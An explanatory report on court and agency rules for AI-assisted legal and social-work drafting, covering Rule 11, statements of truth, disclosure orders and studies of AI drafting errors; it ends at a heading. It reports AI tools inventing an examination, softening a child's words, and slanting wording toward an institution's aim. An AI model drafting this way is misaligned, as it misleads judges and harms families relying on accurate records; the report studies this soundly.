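# Rules for AI-assisted drafting of documents submitted to courts, tribunals and welfare agencies

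## What is filed, who signs it, and what the signature promises

Courts, tribunals and welfare agencies decide many cases largely on documents, such as written claims, lawyers' arguments, witnesses' accounts and social workers' assessments. Lawyers, people without lawyers, benefit claimants and social workers now draft some of these documents with generative AI, software that writes new text in response to an instruction. Since 2023, judges, court systems and professional bodies, most visibly in the United States, have issued rules in response. Some rules require filers to disclose that they used AI, and others require them to certify that they checked the result. Most of the rules are meant to prevent citations of court cases that do not exist.

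Anyone with a legal database can detect an invented case by looking it up, but a database won't reveal other errors, such as a missing fact that would have changed the decision. When AI drafts a document that decides a case, what the signer must check before signing depends on the kind of document, who will read it, and what a signature already promised before AI.

### The documents and their signers

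A pleading sets out a party's claim or defence; English courts call it a statement of case. A brief, or in England a skeleton argument, sets out legal argument and the earlier decisions and statutes that support it. A witness statement gives one person's account of the facts, and an expert report gives a specialist's opinion. Outside the ordinary courts, people claim benefits on a form and can appeal a refusal to a tribunal. Social workers assess whether a child is safe or what care an adult needs, and their agency, and sometimes a court, acts on the assessment.

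| Document | Who writes it | Who signs it | Who relies on it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleading | A lawyer, or a party without one | The lawyer or the party | The judge and the other side | The opponent, in its reply and at trial |
| Brief or skeleton argument | A lawyer, or a party without one | The lawyer or the party | The judge | The opponent, who can look up every authority |
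| Witness statement | Usually a lawyer, from an interview | The witness | The judge, as evidence | The opponent, mainly by cross-examination |
| Expert report | The expert | The expert | The judge, as evidence | The opponent, by questions or a rival expert |
| Benefits claim or appeal | The claimant, often with a helper | Usually the claimant | An agency official; on appeal, a tribunal | Nobody opposes the claim itself; on appeal the agency can respond |
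| Social-work assessment | The social worker, from visits, interviews and files | The social worker, often with a manager's approval | The agency; a court if the case reaches one | The family, if they see it in time |

The signer, the person answerable for a document because their name or signature is on it, often did not draft it. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a consultation paper on civil procedure in England and Wales, describes how solicitors usually prepare witness statements, although the words should be the witness's own. If the solicitor uses AI, the witness signs a text that both the solicitor and the AI have shaped. She may never have seen the source record, meaning the interview notes, recording, case file or other material the draft came from.

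In civil litigation, the other side catches many bad documents because it has a motive to find errors and usually the means. It can look up a citation, produce a contradicting letter or cross-examine the witness, but it is much less likely to notice that a sentence is missing from the record of an interview it did not attend. A first claim for benefits has no opponent. An official compares the form with the agency's own records, and a claimant whose draft leaves out a symptom may be refused. A family can dispute what a social worker wrote about them only after reading it, and by then the agency may have acted.

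### Rule 11

Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024) sets out what a signature promises in US federal courts. Subdivision (a) requires a lawyer who formally represents the party to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. A self-represented person, who has no lawyer, signs personally. The court must strike out an unsigned paper unless the filer promptly corrects the omission. Signers do not normally have to swear to the contents.

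Subdivision (b) gives the signature its meaning. Anyone who signs, files, submits or later argues from a paper certifies four things, on the basis of "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

1. They are not presenting the paper for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
2. Existing law supports its legal contentions, or a nonfrivolous argument exists for changing the law.
3. Its factual contentions have evidence behind them or, where the paper specifically marks them, probably will have after further investigation.
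4. Its denials of the other side's facts rest on the evidence or, where marked, reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

The requirement of reasonable inquiry matters most for AI-assisted drafting. A lawyer who copies a case name from a chatbot without looking it up has not made a reasonable inquiry, even if she sincerely believed the case was real. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held clients who sign court papers to the same objective standard, so good faith alone does not protect them either.

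Subdivision (c) lets the court sanction the lawyer, firm or party responsible for a violation, after notice and a chance to respond. A firm ordinarily shares responsibility for its own lawyers. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion and then wait 21 days, during which the filer can withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can also start the process without a motion. The sanction may be no more severe than deterrence requires. Subdivision (d) exempts discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties before trial.

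Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what signing means.

Apart from the clause on improper purpose, every certification in Rule 11 covers a statement in the document, whether a legal contention, a factual contention or a denial. To keep the promise, a signer needs to do a support check, comparing each statement in the draft with the source to see whether it has a basis. The rule's text does not require a coverage check, which means going through the source to see whether the draft includes each material fact and presents it fairly. A fact is material if it could change the decision.

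Judges have long disagreed about whether signing a court paper also promises that it leaves out nothing important. In *Golden Eagle Distributing Corporation v. Burroughs Corporation* (1986), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a $3,155.50 sanction against the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. The trial judge had penalised the firm partly because its papers did not cite three decisions that he considered contrary to its argument. He read Rule 11 as imposing a duty of candour, which forbids a lawyer to "omit facts critical to the application of the rule of law relied on". The appeals court did not dispute the principle but reversed the sanction. It held that Rule 11 penalises papers that lack a reasonable basis in law or fact, and does not require lawyers to do opposing counsel's research as well as their own. It also reasoned that punishing omissions would lead to more litigation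 about sanctions.

*Golden Eagle* interpreted the 1983 text, which made sanctions mandatory for any violation, and the judges worried about automatic penalties in close cases. Sanctions are now discretionary, which weakens that part of their reasoning, but the text still has no clause on omission. Not all courts have agreed with *Golden Eagle*. The law blog Litigation & Trial contrasts it with *Jorgenson v. County of Volusia* (1988), in which the Eleventh Circuit upheld sanctions against a lawyer who failed to cite adverse precedent. The other side was absent from the proceeding in *Jorgenson*, so no opponent could supply the missing case. A benefits claim is closer to *Jorgenson* in that respect. Lawyers also owe the court a separate professional duty of candour, which does not bind claimants or social workers.

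### The statement of truth

English civil courts use a different formula. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 22*, a chapter of the Civil Procedure Rules, requires certain documents, including statements of case and witness statements, to carry a statement of truth, a declaration of belief that the facts in the document are true. For a witness statement, the Ministry's *Practice Direction 22* prescribes the words "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true." The signer also acknowledges that a false statement made "without an honest belief in its truth" can lead to proceedings for contempt of court.

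Only the witness can sign the statement of truth on a witness statement. A lawyer may sign a statement of case for the client, but the signature vouches for the client's belief, not the lawyer's own. The court takes it to mean that the client authorised the lawyer to sign, and that the lawyer explained its effect and warned the client of the consequences. An unsigned statement of case remains effective unless the court strikes it out, but the party cannot use it as evidence. The court may refuse to admit an unsigned witness statement. A skeleton argument carries no statement of truth, and the Civil Justice Council's working group thinks it enough that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for it. In family proceedings, where social workers give evidence about children, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 17A* prescribes the same wording for witness statements.

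The English formula requires honest belief but does not mention inquiry, so in that respect it demands less than Rule 11. Neither requires anyone to check the document for omissions. Suppose a driver tells his solicitor that he braked as soon as he saw the cyclist, and that he had just looked up from his phone. An AI tool drafts the statement and includes the braking but leaves out the phone. The driver can sign honestly, since he believes every fact stated. A good cross-examiner may still bring out the phone, and a judge may later find the account misleading.

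Some rules use wider wording. Practice Direction 22 has a separate form for costs budgets, in which the signer states that the budget is a "fair and accurate" statement of the costs. In California, the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require anyone who uses generative AI for court material to review it for "accuracy and completeness".

### What generative AI does, and who uses it

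UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) distinguishes generative AI, which creates new content from patterns in data, from the wider field of AI, which has ordered search results in legal databases for decades. The programs that draft text are language models, which take a user's instruction and produce an answer a fragment at a time, each fragment a likely continuation of everything before it. Without sources to work from, a model can produce a convincing case name, court and year for a judgment that no court ever gave. When a model summarizes a text the user supplies, it has to leave out some facts, and its learned patterns largely determine which ones unless the user spells out the legal test that the reader will apply. Legal research products reduce invention by first searching a database of real cases and passing the results to the model, but Jaitley,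 Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, point out that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a case decided, are harder to eliminate.

Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's lawyers use AI, up from 30% two years earlier, most commonly for legal research. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its figure on more than 700 responses. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm lawyers reported using AI at least weekly, and drafting and summarising documents were among the top four uses. These surveys measure different things, and lawyers who care about AI may be more likely to respond, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the upward trend.

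Supervision inside law firms has not kept pace with their use of AI. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a company that sells software to law firms. Of those surveyed, 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plan to write one, and only 9% reported a written policy that the firm enforces. 54% reported no training and no plans for any. In many firms, the signer's own habits may be the main check before a document reaches the court.

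Judges also use AI, but more cautiously. Jaitley and colleagues randomly sampled 502 of 1,738 federal judges, representing the four main types of judge proportionally. They emailed the sample a short questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 of the 502 (22.3%) responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents they file in cases, such as orders and opinions. One third allowed their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy.

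The numbers are somewhat uncertain. Only six appeals judges replied, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less willing to answer. Fifteen respondents who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had earlier reported using some tool at least rarely. In the free-text answers, one judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Others use AI to summarise long documents or to read briefs. When a judge reads an AI summary of a brief that AI also helped to write, a material fact can be lost in either the drafting or the summary.

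### From one standing order to hundreds

Individual judges made the first rules through standing orders, which are ongoing instructions to everyone who files before a particular judge or court. Bodies with wider authority later made rules too.

- May 2023: Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first such order in the United States. The Texas Lawbook describes the flurry of similar orders that came after it.
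- November 2023: the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule of its own.
- June 2024: the court dropped the proposal. In the Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the judges warned that "I used AI" would excuse nobody.
- December 2025: the Eastern District of Texas extended its AI rule from self-represented people to all filers, according to Sidley's *Current AI Usage Rules in the Most Popular Patent Infringement Case Venues* (2026).
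- Early 2026: several of Florida's judicial circuits, which are groups of state trial courts, adopted circuit-wide orders. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* covers those for Miami-Dade and Broward counties.
- 28 May 2026: the Florida Supreme Court amended a statewide rule and displaced the circuits' orders, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) reports.
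- 1 June 2026: New York's statewide rule, Part 161, took effect (LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026) summarises it).

By October 2026 the online tracker in Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* listed 874 entries on AI in drafting or filing, including court decisions, orders and rules. It marked 190 as requiring disclosure or verification, 479 as urging caution and five as prohibiting AI. In September 2026 Sidley found no AI disclosure rule in Delaware's federal district court, several competing versions among judges within single California districts, and a number of judges who had simply referred filers to Rule 11.

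## Four kinds of error in AI drafts, from invented sources to omission and reframing

A draft that cites a nonexistent case or misstates a real one does not meet the certification required by Rule 11. Even if every statement in a draft has a source, the draft can still mislead by leaving out a fact or describing one in softer words.

### How each error arises

A fabrication is content with no source, such as an invented case, quotation or study. Courts in several countries have caught lawyers filing citations that a model invented.

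Fabrication also happens when the model has a source to work from. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI note-takers for doctors. These tools record a meeting, transcribe it and draft a summary or assessment. Two of the three wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. On one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note contained a physical-examination section describing a rash that had only been discussed.

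A misstatement has a real source but reports it wrongly, for example with a wrong figure, date or holding (what a court decided). A model draws its wording partly from the source and partly from patterns in its training, and a familiar pattern can displace what the source contains. Judgments are easy to misstate because they often set out at length the reasoning that the court goes on to reject. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean judicial work, includes a case in which the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's reasoning, held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked decision-making capacity, and sent the case back. One model, A.X 3.1 Light, was asked to check a summary of the case and accepted it, although it said that the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court's reasoning. The summary looked plausible because its invented details resembled ideas that come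 up in capacity disputes. This suggests that a second AI tool used to check a draft may miss a reversed holding.

An omission is a fact that matters to the decision and appears in the source but not in the document. Most of what a summary leaves out does not matter, but a model may also drop the fact that determines whether the legal test is met. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that omissions are hard to catch because, unlike invented claims, they leave the checker no passage to verify.

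Reframing is a change of wording, emphasis or order that alters what the source conveys, even if no single statement is false. It can happen when someone asks a model only to tidy their own text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and AI revisions of people's essays about self-driving cars. The AI revisions raised positive wording by 37–54% and wording associated with trust by 17–53%, while human revisions barely changed either. Negative wording also rose by 24–38%, so the models made the essays more emotional in general. In one example, the AI revision removed the drawbacks of self-driving cars. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that a translation tool may replace offensive language in a victim's or witness's statement, even though that language may be evidence. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child-protection worker used ChatGPT to draft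 a report that played down a risk to the child.

Whether reframing counts as an error depends on the document. A brief is supposed to present the client's case as favorably as possible, and the opponent will answer it. A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, and readers of a social-work assessment take it as a report of what the social worker saw and heard.

The four kinds partly overlap. If a draft shortens "he may have hit her" to "he hit her", it turns a possibility into a fact, which is a misstatement. If it shortens "he hit her once, in 2009" to "he has hit her", the sentence is still true, but it omits how often and how long ago.

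### An invented example report

In this invented example, a social worker visits a family and takes notes, and an AI tool drafts a report for a court that must decide how a child should spend time with her father.

| Visit notes | AI draft | Error | Could an outsider without the notes find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of any research | Cites a study that does not exist | Fabrication | Yes, by searching for the study |
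| The mother attended 11 of 12 appointments | The mother attended 7 | Misstatement | Only with another record, such as the clinic's attendance list |
| The father missed two of six contact sessions because the centre was closed | The father missed two of six contact sessions | Omission | No. The sentence is true and looks complete |
| The child said "I'm scared when Dad shouts" | The child is "sometimes uneasy with her father's tone" | Reframing | No. Nothing indicates that the child used other words |

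A judge, an opposing lawyer or a manager who approves the report from the draft alone can reliably find one of the four errors. The parents can find more if they read the report in time, because the mother knows how many appointments she kept and the father knows that the centre was closed. But only the social worker heard the child, and she may sign the report weeks after the visit, when "uneasy" seems close enough to what the child said.

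The errors also favour different people. The missing reason makes the father look unreliable, and the wrong figure does the same to the mother. The softened quotation helps the father and hides a possible danger to the child. No party has a motive to correct every error, so the usual assumption that an opponent will catch a bad document is only partly true.

### Support and coverage

The support check and the coverage check each yield a percentage:

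- Support = statements in the draft that have a basis in the source ÷ all statements in the draft
- Coverage = material points that the draft fairly reports ÷ all material points in the source

Suppose a source contains 40 material points and a draft makes 30 statements, 29 of which each rest on a different point. Support is 29 ÷ 30, or 97%. Coverage is 29 ÷ 40, or 72.5%, because the draft omits 11 points. If the signer deletes the unsupported statement, support rises to 100% but coverage stays at 72.5%. A draft with only one supported statement and nothing else would have 100% support and 2.5% coverage.

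The same thing happens with the example report. The notes contain four material points: the father's absences, the reason for them, the child's fear and the mother's attendance. A careful signer runs a support check, deletes the invented study and corrects the figure 7 to 11. Of the three remaining statements, the absences and the attendance figure match the notes. A checker who accepts "uneasy" as a paraphrase of "scared" will pass the third as well, so support is 100%. Coverage is only two out of four, because the report omits the reason for the absences and understates the child's fear. The court still reads about a father who skips sessions and a child who mildly dislikes his tone.

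A lenient checker can therefore miss reframing in a support check. Reframing is harder to miss in a coverage check, because the checker reads the child's words before looking for them in the draft.

Neither percentage reflects how much each fact matters. The 11 missing points might all be minor, or one might decide the case.

### The add-back test

American courts have a test for whether a missing fact matters, which they developed for search and arrest warrants. The police apply for a warrant with a sworn statement, called an affidavit. As with a first claim for benefits, there is normally no opponent present to supply what the document leaves out.

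In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), police swore in a warrant affidavit that two of a suspect's co-workers had personally told them what clothes he usually wore. The defence offered to prove that the officers had never interviewed the two men. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant can challenge an affidavit by showing that the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The judge then decides whether the affidavit still shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for the search or arrest, without the false statement. If it does not, the warrant is invalid and the prosecution cannot use the evidence found with it.

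That procedure removes material from the document, and lower courts added the reverse step for omissions. The Ninth Circuit extended *Franks* to misleading omissions in *United States v. Stanert* (1985). In *Wilson v. Russo* (2000), the Third Circuit described correcting the affidavit by striking out what was false, inserting what the officer recklessly left out, and reading the result. The officer in *Wilson* had not told the judge that witnesses described a robber several inches taller than the suspect. The court thought the omission reckless but found probable cause even with the height included, so the suspect lost.

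For an AI draft the test has three steps:

1. Identify the decision the document will inform and the legal test that governs it.
2. Put the missing fact back in the words of the source, or as close to them as possible.
3. Ask whether the decision-maker could now reach a different result.

Two features of warrant law do not carry over well to checking drafts. First, courts intervene only when the officer acted deliberately or recklessly, because the remedy penalises the police. Someone checking a draft before signing it doesn't need to ask whose fault the gap is. Second, the threshold is higher. In *United States v. Colkley* (1990), an affidavit did not mention that six eyewitnesses had failed to pick out the suspect from photographs. The Fourth Circuit held that it was not enough that an omitted fact might have influenced the judge; including it had to defeat probable cause. The court worried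 about endless argument over what else an officer could have put in. That concern makes sense years later, when the remedy is to throw out evidence, but has much less force before signing, when the remedy is to add a sentence. "Could change the decision" is therefore the better threshold for a draft.

In the example report, adding "because the centre was closed" removes any suggestion that the father lacks commitment, which could change how much contact the court allows. Restoring "I'm scared when Dad shouts" could lead the court to order supervised contact. Restoring a detail such as the colour of the sofa, if the notes recorded it, would not affect the court's decision.

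Several minor facts can each fail the test alone and still change the outcome together. A disability benefit claimant may mention a bad night, a fall and a missed meal. None is decisive alone, but together they describe someone who cannot live unaided. Adding back every omitted fact under consideration at once is safer, as courts do when they read a corrected affidavit as a whole. The test also works only on facts that someone has noticed are missing, so it depends on an earlier coverage check.

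### How often the errors occur

The most direct measurements from both checks come from medicine. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors review 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript in both directions, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no basis in the transcripts. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information missing from the notes.

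The doctors also marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which amounts to an add-back test for medicine. They rated 44% of the unsupported sentences as major, against 16.7% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that difference, but omissions were so much more common that they produced 286 major errors, against 84 from unsupported sentences. A doctor who checked these notes only for unsupported sentences would have missed more than three-quarters of the major errors.

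Those totals average 18 set-ups, and the results varied widely between them. In one series, changes to the instructions, including a list of rules on style, cut major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing produced 47 major omissions, compared with 24 for a structured instruction. The team was testing prompts from its own product, on one model from 2023.

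People leave things out too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. A fair test of an AI draft is to compare it with what the signer would otherwise have written.

The best recent evidence on legal documents is *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026). *GAVEL* tested 12 models on the court papers from 100 American civil-rights cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. It compared their summaries with ones written by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and the remedy sought. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.6 on precision (how much of its content matched the experts') and 55.3 on recall (how much of the experts' content it included). Ten of the 12 models scored at least ten points higher on precision than on recall. Settlements and related cases were among the items the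 models most often left out, and a tired reader might not notice that either was missing.

Dou and colleagues scored the models against experts' summaries, so a true statement that the expert had left out counted against the model. The scores therefore don't strictly measure support and coverage, and the 66.6 does not mean that a third of the content was wrong. The gap between the two scores is still informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined checklist score fell by about 10% between the shortest and the longest case files. Working through the documents in chunks and collecting checklist items along the way raised recall by 28 points on average over the top models' summaries.

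Omissions may also affect some people more than others. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 records of older people's care needs from a London local authority. He made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender, and had four models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike, but Google's Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times against 105. In one pair of summaries, the man went into hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the otherwise identical record had "subsequent health complications".

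Rickman also checked whether the models invented diagnoses. He found 18 cases across nearly 1.6 million opportunities to insert a medical term that was not in the record, so Gemma's pattern came mainly from what it left out about women. A support check on any one of those summaries would probably have found nothing wrong. A coverage check could have caught the missing chest infection, but it would not have revealed the pattern. Only a comparison across many people shows that a tool understates one group's needs, and individual signers cannot make that comparison. Both models were small and dated from 2024, and the records were no longer than 500 words.

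AI summaries of research, which matter for expert reports, tend to omit the research's qualifications. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than the original's, such as a claim about patients in general based on a finding about the patients in a trial. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts contained one in 65 cases, and in 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries from Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

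In one case, the original study reported that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people on particular treatments, with no effect on body mass index. The AI summary called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option". An expert witness who relied on that summary would give the court an opinion that the trial does not support. Some of the shifts Peters and Chin-Yee counted are milder, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated", so the totals overstate how many summaries would mislead a judge.

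Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured reframing in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews, and used another model to label each text positive, negative or neutral. The label differed between the original and its summary in 21.86% of cases, and most of these changes were to or from neutral. For each model and kind of text, at most 4.0% of summaries changed from positive to negative or from negative to positive. The usual effect was closer to the example report's "uneasy" than to a false statement. The models were old and mostly small, and product reviews are very different from witness accounts.

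Newer models show the same tendency when they have a purpose to serve. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model set-ups, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with an aim, such as increasing enrolment. The aim hardly affected which facts the models included, and for GPT-5.4 it made no difference on average, but it did affect the wording and order. The study scored the wording of each mention of a fact from −1 (against the institution's aim) to 1 (for it), and the aim raised every model's average score by between 0.15 and 0.30.

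With only six facts to report, the models were unlikely to omit any. But the civil-rights summaries show that models do omit material from long case files. Together, the two studies suggest that models omit facts when the source is long and reframe them because of the instruction, though nobody has tested this directly on court documents. Many legal drafts start from an instruction that favors a particular outcome. A lawyer asks for a statement that supports the client, and an agency might configure its tool to justify closing cases. The finished document does not normally include the instruction.

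The older figures are a poor guide to the current error rate, which could be higher or lower. Stronger models have replaced nearly all of those tested, which should reduce plain mistakes. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models in their sample overgeneralised more than the older ones.

Measured error rates also depend on how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues' study of AI note-takers covered 565 notes, produced in June and August 2026 from 142 recorded or scripted consultations, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. They then had the same AI reviewer recheck a sample of the suspected errors. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any error it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in their count, compared with 54% to 86% in four earlier audits by human reviewers. The results were much closer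 when studies counted the share of notes with an omission, which was 15.4% (verified) in their study and 18% in another. A vendor's accuracy claim therefore means little unless the vendor explains what it counted as an error.

### Whether software can find what is missing

Because a coverage check takes time, agencies and law firms will be tempted to have a second AI model do it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one planted error. The checkers had access to the transcript and scored both notes. The study measured how often the flawed note scored lower, which would be 0.5 by chance. Eight checker designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instruction or taking several votes did not produce a usable check.

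The checker performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two versions found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. Both versions failed when the note left out the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact in passing elsewhere.

Karkehabadi and colleagues test for omissions by changing one fact in the source, for instance "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measuring how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should drop noticeably if the summary includes the fact and change little if it doesn't. On 80 pairs of summaries, the method rated a summary with an omission as more likely to have one than a complete summary 76–83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best method that did not alter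 the source. The advantage mostly disappeared once the researchers corrected for the model's sensitivity to changes of wording.

Both approaches depend on a list of facts that matter, and models don't reliably draw one up on their own. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade how important the same details were, the models agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written standard for what counts as critical, agreement between two graders rose to 0.66. For a court report, someone who knows the legal test the judge will apply has to write a standard based on that test before the software starts.

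## Rules that require filers to disclose AI use

A disclosure rule requires filers to say whether, and sometimes how, they used AI. It sets no standard for the document's accuracy. Many orders also contain a certification rule, which requires the signer to vouch that someone made particular checks. The two duties often appear in the same sentence, so it is easy to mistake the benefits of checking for benefits of disclosure.

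The first orders followed a New York case in which a lawyer relied on ChatGPT for research and filed six decisions that appeared not to exist. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) quotes the rules that four American judges and two Canadian courts issued between 30 May and 26 June 2023, each worded differently. Judge Starr in Texas required a certificate from every lawyer or self-represented person at the start of their involvement in a case. Judge Michael Baylson's order in Pennsylvania covered AI of any kind, generative or not. Judge Stephen Vaden of the U.S. Court of International Trade required filers to name the program and identify the passages it had drafted, because he was worried about leaks of confidential business information. Manitoba's court required filers to say how they had used AI, and Yukon's required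 them to say which tool they had used and for what purpose.

### What triggers the duty, and what the filer must say

Four later texts show how far the rules still differ. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) adopted Local Rule 7.2(f), which has applied across the district since September 2024. Law360 Pulse's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* describes the AI policy that Magistrate Judge José Arteaga added to his procedures in Pennsylvania. In Colorado, federal District Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) governs filings in her cases. Canada's Federal Court, which hears mostly immigration cases, set out its expectations in a notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024).

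| Rule | Trigger | What the filer must say | Effect of saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Local Rule 7.2(f) | Using generative AI to prepare a brief | That they used it, on the first page under a set heading; which parts, only if the judge asks | The party certifies that it used no generative AI |
| Judge Arteaga's policy | AI-generated portions of a document | Which portions, which tools, and that someone has checked every citation | Possible referral to the state bar, a fine or another sanction |
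| Judge Wang's order | Every filing, with or without AI | Whether the drafters used generative AI; if so, that a human reviewed its language for accuracy and that the citations are real. Everyone who helped draft must sign | The judge may strike out the filing, and the party can refile |
| Canadian Federal Court notice | Content that AI created, in a role like a co-author's | In the first paragraph, that AI generated content, and in which paragraphs if not throughout | Nothing on the face of the document; if the court finds undeclared AI content, possible costs or contempt proceedings |

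The Texas AI disclosure rule covers only briefs. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a federal judge found that a self-represented man could not have broken the rule even if he had used AI to write his amended complaint. A party first sets out the facts in a complaint, so an omission there can do more damage than one in a brief.

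The Canadian rule requires filers to declare content that came directly from AI. They need not declare that AI suggested changes to a human draft, or criticised it, if a person then considered the suggestions and made the changes. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video in which Justice Alan Diner explains the distinction. He advises filers to ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Filers must disclose that they asked a chatbot for the leading cases, even if a lawyer then verified every one. They must also disclose using AI to translate a decision, but not running a grammar checker.

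The exemption for suggested edits can allow AI to reframe a document without disclosure. Models asked to revise people's essays changed the essays' tone far more than human editors did. A lawyer who accepts thirty AI suggestions one at a time, each slightly softening a client's account, may change what the account conveys without having to file a declaration.

The rules also differ in what a reader can infer when a filing doesn't mention AI. In Canada, a filing without a declaration may contain no AI content, or its author may have ignored the notice. Under the Texas rule, a filing without a disclosure certifies that no AI was used, so a lawyer who hides AI use has made a false certification. Judge Wang's order requires a certificate on every paper, even those written without AI, so a missing one is immediately visible. Under all of these rules, a false statement that nobody used AI looks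 the same as a true one.

Judge Wang's rule requires human review of all AI-drafted language for accuracy, but her sample certificate covers only counsel's manual review of the cited authority. A lawyer who copies the sample might check the cases but not the facts. The sample also includes a statement that the client knew of and consented to the AI use, which the rule does not mention.

### What readers do with the statement

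The argument for disclosure is that it shows the court and the opponent what to check. Paul Crampton, then chief justice of the Federal Court, explained in CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* that lawyers usually assume that a case another lawyer cites exists and stands for what that lawyer says. Once they know AI generated the text, they may check every citation and statement more carefully. Justice Diner expects opposing counsel to do most of this checking, although judges and their law clerks can also do it. The only reason given in the notice is that the declaration lets the court and the parties "govern themselves accordingly".

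The argument is sound for citations. If a declaration lists ten of a document's sixty paragraphs, an opponent with two hours to spare knows which authorities to look up first. But a list of paragraph numbers cannot show what the document omits.

Judges disagree about whether a declaration should change how they read a filing. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of the Northern District of Illinois wrote in his *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Fuentes* (2024) that disclosure helped him confirm the accuracy of legal research but was "not intended to trigger greater judicial scrutiny" of the brief. These two aims are hard to reconcile, because disclosure cannot help anyone find an error if it leads to no extra checking. The Canadian notice is more workable because it promises only that the court will not draw an adverse inference from a declaration, so a judge can still look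 up the cases.

Judge Vaden's 2023 order was more specific about what could follow a disclosure, allowing any party to file a motion for whatever relief it believed the disclosed facts justified. This suits his concern with confidentiality, since a company might want to act immediately if a rival's lawyer had put the company's trade secrets into a chatbot.

### Objections to disclosure

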